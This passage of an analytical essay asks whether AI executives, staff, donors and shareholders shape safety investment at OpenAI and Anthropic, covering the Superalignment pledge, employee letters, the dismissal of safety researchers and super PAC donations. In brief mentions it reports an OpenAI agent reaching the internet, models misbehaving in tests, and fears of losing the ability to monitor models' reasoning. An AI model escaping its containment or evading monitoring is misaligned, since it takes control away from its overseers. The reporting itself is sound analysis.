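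Altman's version is partly consistent with the original pledge, which mentioned many teams. But the original promised the compute for superintelligence alignment and described OpenAI's work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as additional. If that work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet the target mostly with work it would have done anyway. The four years end in July 2027, so on the most generous reading OpenAI still has time. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the compute it has delivered.

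### Would someone else have kept it?

An economist who favours the single-actor model can explain both the promise and the shortfall without mentioning Altman. In 2023 OpenAI was competing for researchers, many of whom worried about AI. Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". Any chief executive in that position would have had reason to promise a lot of compute and, once the researchers had stayed, to give the chips to teams whose products brought in revenue.

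The dispute about Sutskever gives this explanation some support. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems got worse after the board crisis, when Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Both accounts could be right, in which case the team was short of compute even when one of its leaders was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a member of the board. A powerful advocate may have helped, but apparently not enough to bring the team anywhere near a fifth.

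Still, competition doesn't force anyone to announce a number. A more cautious chief executive could have promised 3% and delivered it, or published a schedule that the team could have cited when someone refused its requests. Altman's preferences may also have mattered. He told the New Yorker in 2026 that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", as Tech Brew reports, and said only vaguely that OpenAI would keep running safety projects. He said this three years after the pledge, though, and his public views have changed a good deal. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman AI might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, but a decade later he was writing cheerfully about the better things AI would provide.

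Mowshowitz thinks Altman emphasised the dangers of AI when that was useful to him and played them down when it wasn't, and says Altman may have been following his incentives throughout. If so, his message changed because his situation changed, not because he did, which would support the single-actor model, at least for this chief executive. But this is evidence about what Altman said, not about how much the company spent on safety. Adapting one's opinions to the company's needs is also a personal trait, and the board could have hired someone more stubborn.

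### The founders who left

Dario Amodei, who once led safety work at OpenAI, came to believe that the problem was Sam Altman himself. In 2019, while OpenAI was arranging an investment from Microsoft, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top demand was to preserve a clause in OpenAI's charter that required OpenAI to stop competing with any developer that came closer to building human-level AI safely, and to give that developer its resources. Under this clause, OpenAI would have accepted a delay of any length to its own work, which is a larger sacrifice for safety than setting aside any number of chips.

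Altman agreed, according to the New Yorker passages that Mowshowitz quotes. As the deal was closing, however, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any such merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

Accepting the provision and denying that it existed may have different causes. Almost any chief executive who wanted Microsoft's money might have had to accept the provision, since few investors would pay for a company that could hand everything to a rival. But neither Microsoft nor competition required Altman to deny that it was there, if he did. The denial seems to have mattered as much to Amodei as the provision, and he wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Relations got worse, and Amodei's notes describe a meeting at which Altman told him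 and his sister Daniela that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. Daniela brought in the executive, who denied saying anything, and a person briefed on the exchange recalled that Altman then denied making the claim. Altman remembers accusing them only of political behaviour.

In 2020 the Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. The two companies had different leaders and almost the same competitors, which is about as close to a controlled comparison as the industry offers. Anthropic gave more formal power to people with no financial interest in the company. But it also raised large sums from investors, competed to build the most capable models, and withdrew its promise to pause because rivals might not stop. The change of leader seems to have made little difference to the largest question, whether to race at all, which suggests that Altman was not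 the whole problem.

Smaller differences between OpenAI and Anthropic are hard to attribute to their chief executives, because some of the people at OpenAI who worried most about safety moved to Anthropic, so the companies' staff differed too. If Anthropic now spends a larger share of its compute on safety, which nobody has shown, the staff might be the reason.

The departure also added a competitor, which in Gan's model makes a catastrophe much more likely. Someone else might have founded another company anyway. But if the Amodeis left because of how Altman treated them, their quarrel with him helps explain the competitive pressure that both companies now give as a reason for moving fast.

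### A few days without Altman

OpenAI's board nearly created the ideal experiment when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, because the chief executive changed while the company's rivals and chips stayed the same. If the dismissal had lasted, we could have seen how a successor responded to the Superalignment team's requests.

It's less clear that a successor would have approved them. Sutskever had assembled about seventy pages of Slack messages and other material for his fellow directors, and one memo began with a list of Altman's alleged habits, starting with lying. Sutskever concluded that this behaviour didn't create a suitable environment for building safe AI, but his complaint was mainly about honesty, and a more honest chief executive might have told the team plainly that it would get 2%.

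A chief executive's honesty can also affect safety, because a board can only correct problems it knows about. The New Yorker reports that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review. Altman didn't mention this during many hours of briefing the board. Tasha McCauley, a director, learned of the breach from an employee who took her aside after a meeting. The board had the formal authority to object, but the chief executive largely controlled the information it needed. If the report is right, Altman personally affected safety in a way that wouldn't appear in any budget.

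Altman returned within days. He had set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house, and he says his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. A technology executive who had worked with him described him as "unbelievably persuasive". On an individual-level explanation, a less gifted politician would have stayed dismissed. An economist might reply that employees and investors had a lot of money at stake and would have fought for any chief executive who seemed likely to make them rich. This is plausible because OpenAI's staff owned equity, but we still don't know how they would have treated a successor they trusted to run an equally valuable company.

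The board crisis is therefore better evidence of who can remove a chief executive than of what difference removal would make. The investigation that followed might have helped, but it produced no written report.

### Did the cost of AI leave any choice?

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left in 2018, sued Altman and the company, arguing that they had in effect stolen a charity by turning it into a business. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman testified that spring that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed. This is a pure single-actor argument, because if Altman was right, anyone in his job would have had to do the same or give up building frontier AI.

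Musk is an unusually good test case because he was a real alternative to Altman. OpenAI says that Musk himself wanted a for-profit structure and sued only after failing to get control. Altman testified that in 2017 Musk insisted on complete control of a proposed for-profit subsidiary. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Musk said he needed complete control only at the beginning but wouldn't commit to that in a contract. Altman recalled that when Musk's co-founders asked what would happen if he died, Musk suggested that control might pass to his children. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk repeatedly tried to have his car company, Tesla, absorb OpenAI.

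Altman had an interest in describing Musk this way. If his account is roughly right, though, the two men disagreed much less about whether to seek profit than about who would be in charge. OpenAI would probably have become a business under Musk too, perhaps as part of Tesla. In that case, the cost of chips would have pushed OpenAI toward profit under either man, but their dispute would still have decided who had the power to set a safety budget.

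The need for money also left many of the terms open. When OpenAI first created a capped-profit company, director Holden Karnofsky objected that the deal seriously undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it, but the minutes record an abstention, which OpenAI says several employees remember. OpenAI later dropped the cap, and its nonprofit now holds 26% of the company. A tougher negotiator might have kept more for the nonprofit or refused Microsoft its veto. Altman testified that he had no alternative, but his testimony was about raising the money at all and doesn't show that these were the only terms on offer.

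Former directors and executives also testified at the trial that Altman was dishonest, and Musk's lawyer accused him of creating a toxic culture of lying. Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and said there had been misunderstandings with the board but that he hadn't tried to deceive it. The case ended because Musk had sued too late. So nobody ruled on whether OpenAI could have paid for its research another way, and the testimony remains a set of conflicting memories from people who are now competitors.

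### Amodei's six weeks

Race models are least able to explain decisions like the one Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

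Amodei seems to have had a real choice. No incident had forced the delay, shareholders who wanted to stop it couldn't have outvoted the founders, and he had already argued in a September essay that companies should slow down. Altman's company also halted some training in 2026, but only after alarming test results in August and a security failure in September. We would expect this difference if Amodei were more willing than Altman to slow down for safety, but with so few decisions to compare, it could also reflect the two companies' staff, finances or luck.

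The delay may also have done Anthropic little harm. Its smaller-scale research continued, and its staff could use the time to prepare. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses only about 1.5% of its value. A chief executive who cares moderately about the public, or who thinks customers will reward caution, could easily accept a loss of that size. A year's delay, or a delay when Anthropic was about to run out of money, would be much stronger evidence of Amodei's personal influence.

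Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of its length. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic is only one of several companies near the frontier, and the others could keep training.

A leader's effect on the danger therefore depends on how far the leader can move the company and how far the company can move the industry. Amodei could apparently delay Anthropic by six weeks on his own judgement, so competition didn't dictate its schedule. Competition had much more influence on what the delay accomplished. The estimate would be too low if other chief executives responded by waiting as well, which can happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model when racing is moderately dangerous. It would be too high if they used the six weeks to catch up and Anthropic then decided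 waiting again was too risky.

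## Do researchers and engineers change what their companies do?

In September 2026 Amodei and Altman both said that AI companies should slow down, six weeks after more than a thousand people who work at those companies had signed a letter about slowing down. The staff may not have persuaded their bosses, since the bosses had been watching the same models misbehave and Amodei had signed the letter himself.

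### Why an executive might listen

The best AI researchers are very hard to replace. The Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for them pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

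AI workers' scarce skills give them the most influence when they act together. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, cites Haydn Belfield's observation that these workers also share a fairly coherent culture, which makes organising easier. In 2018 Google employees pressed the company into withdrawing from Project Maven, a US military project. Reis adds that staff seem to have resisted military work less in recent years, even though companies were competing harder than ever to hire them. This suggests that bargaining power leads to protest only when workers want to use it.

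Researchers also know things that executives don't. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an employee who alone understands a question effectively decides it. The same knowledge makes researchers' public warnings hard to dismiss. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his posts drew more than 150 million views, and senators as far apart politically as Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations.

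The threat to leave worked at OpenAI in November 2023. Wired quoted a letter in which 490 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman days earlier, also signed it. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, so they risked little by leaving. People who want to leave over safety rarely have an offer like that, because most of the companies that would hire them are competing to build the same technology.

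Enough of them also have to act together. Suppose that delaying a model by a month would cost a company $600 million, and that each researcher who left would cost it $20 million in lost work. The delay would be justified only if more than thirty researchers threatened to resign and the executives believed them. But each of those researchers might have to give up $3 million in shares, and each would rather the others resigned. Open letters can help because people learn how many of their colleagues agree with them, although signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

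Job applicants can influence companies without anyone resigning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. Mowshowitz likes the idea, but warns in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that applicants may praise the practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what researchers want.

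### What stops them

Most employees are easier to replace than the few researchers on enormous pay. AI may weaken their position further, because engineers have less leverage over their employers when a model can do their work. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models had gone in four years from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

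Shares discourage people from leaving, and perhaps also from asking for a delay that might lower the share price. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and staff must stay for six before they own any stock, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He therefore gave up all his stock, but someone who had accumulated shares for several years would have had much more to lose. The effect may reverse once employees can sell their shares, because people who are already rich can afford to quit.

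Confidentiality rules limit what staff can say. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They also asked for protection from retaliation.

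A company can also get rid of a troublesome team without firing anyone. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, from the same year, describes a pattern in which executives set up an idealistic team, lose enthusiasm and gradually cut its funding. When its members protest in public, the company breaks up the team and says its work is now everyone's responsibility. OpenAI's treatment of Superalignment fits this description well.

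### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of nearly a dozen companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance too fast for people to understand or control. They asked only that the US government back an international effort to build the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

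Some news reports made the letter's request sound stronger than it was. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold) began with staff urging the government to slow AI down. As Stan pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), they were asking for the ability to slow it down later. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this more limited request was a large part of the letter's success, since people could sign without agreeing that the time had come to slow down or that AI might kill everyone.

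Stan counted 1,134 signatures late on the first day. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) appeared the next day, and Mowshowitz put the count at 1,224 that same day. The total later reached 1,386, so the much greater public alarm in September can have added at most 162 names.

Many of the people who run research at the leading companies signed the letter. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and the chief scientists of Anthropic and Meta. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer also signed, as did Jan Leike, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Amodei had signed by the afternoon of the first day. Mowshowitz's list of prominent OpenAI signers doesn't include Altman, though OpenAI endorsed the letter.

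Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, compared the number of signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

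Jasmine Wang, then a program manager on OpenAI's safety team, guessed that the final 1,386 signatories were 8–10% of all frontier AI employees. That would mean there were only about 14,000 to 17,000 such employees, far fewer than Trask found at three companies. On Trask's headcount, 1,386 people would be 5.3% of the three companies' staff, and the true share must be lower because some signatories worked elsewhere. The share of researchers who signed was probably higher, since the LinkedIn headcount also includes salespeople and office staff.

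The letter is weaker evidence of pressure on executives than the list of names suggests. The signers asked the government to act, not their employers, and at Anthropic anyone who signed was agreeing with the chief executive. They also largely accepted the race models' account of their own companies. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. Individualists would usually cite these people as the ones who make a difference, but many of the signers seem to agree with the economists on this question. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, was an exception. He wanted the companies to start designing ways to slow down rather than wait for the government.

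### From a resignation to an essay

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large stage of training a model. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that he was leaving the industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

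Coxon criticised the two companies for different reasons. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in how much was at stake. At Anthropic they had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* quotes him calling this a "hubristic gamble". He didn't accuse Anthropic of faking its safety work. He told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, but expected the pressure to make people cut corners later. So even the most famous protest by an individual employee was mainly about the competitive pressure on the company.

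Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control. In a group chat, an Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had only said what they had all been saying, according to a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times.

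On Thursday 10 September, two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind voiced similar concerns. The same day Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She suggested that people who were staying think about how to use their leverage. On Friday Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he worried AI would kill everyone. Six people told the New York Times that employees were also urging top executives to pause development.

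That week, Altman told OpenAI's whole staff that the company might slow down, perhaps together with several others, but that some competitors might refuse (The Business Times, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first of these. Amodei added that he didn't mean halting training. Altman agreed the same day and also promised to let in outside evaluators, while Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, supported the general idea.

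### Three dismissals

Less than three weeks later, on 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Wang and two other members of its safety staff, the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that OpenAI had brought in to examine it.

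The three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees on 8 October, and each gave a separate account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). He believed he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

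Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI blamed her for opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and its IT staff hadn't removed the access when she asked. In their letter, the three added that she had told an executive when she opened a sensitive message by accident, and that they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes these passages.

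OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. OpenAI didn't say what the additional breach was.

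Outsiders can't tell from this who is right, because a company would keep the details of a dismissal private whether or not it had good reasons to. They can check one of the three's fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. In November, OpenAI signed an agreement with METR and three other evaluators.

The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking openly even if they were justified. Employees who don't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell how much they can safely say to an evaluator. The three researchers asked OpenAI to publish clear rules about this. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company now has to make some sacrifice to show that people can criticise it without harming their careers.

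The episode also suggests that scarce skills protect some people more than others. Korbak and Balesni led an influential paper on monitoring AI, so OpenAI couldn't easily replace them as safety researchers. But losing them probably did little to delay its next product.

### The November reports

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' most advanced unreleased models could be released safely. It cited more than two dozen people with knowledge of the internal debates. Some staff thought the problems could be fixed and others wanted to stop training new models, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Another option was to keep future models for use inside the companies, according to Infobae's summary of the Axios report. Several employees said that executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks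 were, and feared that those executives would put profit first.

OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements might slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes both replies.

So at least two dozen people were still willing to talk to reporters after the October dismissals. But the researcher Axios quoted was anonymous, whereas Hubinger, Kirsch and the OpenAI safety researcher Julie Steele had all spoken under their own names in September. Staff may have become more afraid, or they may just have been more careful because unreleased models are confidential.

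### Did the staff cause the slowdown?

Executives' statements changed more clearly than their companies' spending did. If staff changed what the companies did, we should be able to find money or staff time that the companies would otherwise have kept, or a delay they would otherwise have avoided.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What it cost the company |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI halts a stage of Astra's training after the break-in | At least two weeks |
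| By 2 September | Anthropic pauses some training | Some delay |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | – |
| 12 September | Amodei and Altman promise access for evaluators | Staff time and some secrecy |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training after an agent reaches the internet | 11 days |
| 30 November | Amodei announces a delay to Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks |

Coxon's resignation can't have caused the two earlier pauses, although quieter pressure from staff might have. OpenAI's September pause followed a security failure that would have alarmed almost any management. The evaluators and the six-week delay are therefore the best candidates for staff influence. Anthropic's spokesperson had already mentioned delays to pretraining in the Axios report of 24 November, so the company wasn't reacting to that article. The debates the article described may well have contributed, however.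 Neither company has shown that safety now gets a larger share of its computing power.

The best evidence of staff influence concerns politics. Researchers and other employees told Axios that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California requiring independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a $25 million political donation to a group that some researchers had criticised. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's policies ultimately depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. Both sides have a stake in their account, since employees like to think they have influence and companies don't like to look as if they give in to it. Axios's sources also said that executives were adapting to a political backlash, which could have produced the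 same change without the staff's help.

Another possibility is that executives already agreed. Anthropic said in June, before the break-in and the letter, that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI. Altman discussed the need for pacing with White House officials in July, and said in September that it had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. But Amodei wrote in his September essay that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, and that only the last few months had convinced him it was necessary. Anthropic's June statement also supported only having the option to slow down, which is a much smaller commitment than deciding to use it.

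The Hugging Face break-in could explain why executives and staff moved in the same direction. Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons, and Coxon said it had increased his fears. Nine people told the New York Times that employees of several companies had met to discuss what to do about it. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that Coxon also thought the break-in had made agreements between American companies more likely. The break-in can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's June statement came before it. Amodei's other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which also worried the letter's signers.

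Comparing companies helps a little. Anthropic had the largest share of signers and was the only company to announce a long delay that no incident had prompted, as we would expect if staff pressure mattered. But Anthropic also attracts people who share Amodei's concerns, so its staff and its chief executive might have reached the same conclusion separately. OpenAI had about a third of Anthropic's share of signers and still stopped some training in the summer, after its own agents caused the trouble, which fits the idea that executives were reacting to events.

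The shared evidence therefore probably explains most of the change of direction. Staff seem to have affected when executives spoke and what they proposed. Amodei borrowed the name of the employees' letter for his essay, and Wang is said to have coined the term "pacing". Amodei must have been thinking about the subject for some time, but without Coxon he might have published weeks later. Altman might also not have matched the promise about evaluators the same day.

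### Ten people in an unwilling company

Staff and executives at Anthropic agreed about a great deal, so we can't infer from their cooperation what employees can achieve where the leadership isn't interested. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered that case in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagined a company in a great hurry that expresses concern about the dangers of AI without meaning it. Ten of its employees are seriously worried that a model might act against its developers.

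The ten can't win an argument with the chief executive, so they have to make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. Their work has to be cheap, and it mustn't make anyone else's job harder, or other teams would soon get rid of it. Shlegeris thinks many start-ups let people do roughly what they like within those limits. The ten could collect evidence of danger that might persuade others, or put simple precautions in place themselves. Worried people outside the company, who would far outnumber those inside, could prepare research for the ten to use. He concludes that ten such people could reduce the danger substantially, and that every major developer should have some.

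This gives worried employees a reason to stay. Shlegeris says he usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He doesn't apply this advice to Anthropic, where many others would do the work anyway. An employee may therefore make the most difference at the company least interested in safety, where the job is also likely to be the most unpleasant.

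Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing power, a figure that commenters debated. One, who had persuaded him to raise it, argued that ten people out of about a thousand researchers would get 1%, and could get more by choosing projects that were also useful for other reasons. A sceptic also started at 1% but lowered it to perhaps 0.3%, because the ten wouldn't be building large models and the company would presumably value their work less than other people's, since otherwise someone would already be doing it. The sceptic thought an unusually well-chosen group might get 1%. Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised Superalignment.

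That comparison looks right, since the pledge could have come to little more than 1% of OpenAI's compute over four years. If Superalignment's roughly 25 people really got 1–2%, ten people would have had 0.4–0.8% at the same rate per person. OpenAI disputes parts of that story, and it was a smaller company then, but the calculation supports the lower estimates. A group without a leader as senior as Sutskever, in a company that cared less about safety, would presumably get even less.

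The sceptic didn't think the exact share mattered much, because people can do useful safety work with 0.3%. His main objection was that almost anything useful disrupts other people's work. Even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting someone. Shlegeris replied that the sceptic was generalising too much from Google, which has unusually complicated systems, but the sceptic expected most staff at Anthropic and OpenAI to agree with him. If the sceptic is right, the ten need their colleagues' time more than they need chips, and colleagues in a hurry have little time to spare.

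Other commenters suggested the company might stop sharing information between teams, or refuse to hire worried people once it learned that they caused trouble. If AI could do most of the research, a small trusted group might also carry on in secret without the ten.

Events at OpenAI in 2026 point to another difficulty. Shlegeris's ten depend heavily on outside help, but Korbak and Balesni both say OpenAI objected to how they dealt with outside safety organisations. If their accounts are accurate, working with outsiders can make it easier for a company to fire its safety staff than to leave them alone, even when its leaders say they agree with the staff.

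## Lobbyists, political donors and shareholders

Lobbyists, political donors and shareholders can affect how much a company spends on safety, though they rarely decide how it uses its chips. Lobbyists and donors try to shape the law, which may set a minimum for every company. Shareholders, including employees who own shares, influence how much a company gains or loses by doing more than the minimum.

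Suppose three weeks of testing would earn a company the most money, but a law requires five. A lobbyist who persuades legislators to require only four cuts testing by a week. If investors and customers came to value caution enough to make six weeks the most profitable choice, the company would test for six weeks whether or not the lobbyist succeeded.

### Brockman's $25 million

In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a new super PAC. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on American elections but can't give money to candidates or plan advertising with them. Fortune (2025) reported that the group's network would spend $100 million supporting AI-friendly politicians in both parties. The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards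 as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Delay is a large part of safety investment, so the group could affect how much safety investment the law requires.

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), records $12.5 million each from Brockman and his wife, Anna, on 12 September 2025. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz had given $25 million three weeks earlier. By the end of March 2026 the group had raised $75.5 million, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that $75 million of it came from four people: the Brockmans and the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

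News reports sometimes gave larger figures, probably because they counted promises. Gold (2026), in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*, put donations from Brockman and OpenAI's investors at more than $100 million in February, about twice what the group had reported receiving by the end of 2025. The Brockmans had promised the group $50 million, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, but they paid half. They also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump, bringing their total to the two groups to $50 million.

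An early target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that sets safety and reporting requirements for frontier developers. Fortune (2026) reports that when Bores ran for Congress, groups that favour regulation spent $19 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to stop him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who promised not to take direction from either side. Large donations can also provoke opponents to give. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) describes a cryptocurrency investor, Jacob Eliosoff, who started funding candidates open to AI regulation after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising.

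Some OpenAI researchers disliked the company's connection to Leading the Future. In May 2026 employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about it at a tense meeting, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed the statement and said he disliked a lot of what he had heard about Leading the Future.

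In September Brockman told staff that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". In a message quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, he wrote that the group "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction for people there. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits staff pressure for the decision, and Brockman's explanation supports this. But progressive Democrats had also campaigned to make the group's money a political liability, and an online campaign had urged customers to cancel ChatGPT because of Brockman's support for Trump.

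### Did the company donate?

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has never given to a super PAC or a candidate, that the Brockmans donated in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directs Leading the Future nor can see its operations. The filings also list the Brockmans as the donors. List and Pettit's account suggests that a group acts only when people use its procedures to act for it. On that account, the donation would be OpenAI's only if the board or an authorised executive approved it on the company's behalf, and nobody has shown that they did.

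The separation wasn't complete, though. Lehane advised the group when it was starting up. Transformer reports that people in AI policy circles believe he also picked one of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, and neither organisation denied this when asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliated nonprofit called Build American AI, named OpenAI as one of his four funders and said that the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company gave anything. Leamer may have meant Brockman when he said "OpenAI", but outsiders can't check because the nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors.

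Brockman also connected the donations to OpenAI's mission, which he called "bigger than companies" in a WIRED interview summarised in Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. On this evidence, the donations were personal, but Brockman's job at OpenAI made them a problem for the company.

Anthropic gave as a company, announcing $20 million in February 2026 for Public First Action, which supports more regulation, and had given at least $40 million by October. Lehane told CNN that OpenAI stayed out because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. The distinction between company and personal donations matters for prediction because a personal donation can end when one person changes his mind. An economist with a single-actor model might still ignore it, since Brockman's money served OpenAI's commercial interests even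 though he gave it personally.

### OpenAI and the state bills

OpenAI's leaders publicly opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill to regulate AI developers. In the spring of 2026, the company supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Employees were disappointed, and within weeks OpenAI withdrew its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. This is the Illinois transparency bill, and it also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. By the start of October, OpenAI had also backed California's auditing bill, at the last minute.

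None of this committed OpenAI to a particular amount of safety spending. A company can publish its safety plans and pass an audit while giving its safety researchers very few chips. But audits take staff time, and they make it harder for a company to neglect a published plan without anyone noticing.

OpenAI employees say they helped change the company's position. A source close to the Trump administration, who had no reason to flatter them, agrees, and complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI on policy. The order of events in Illinois also fits this explanation.

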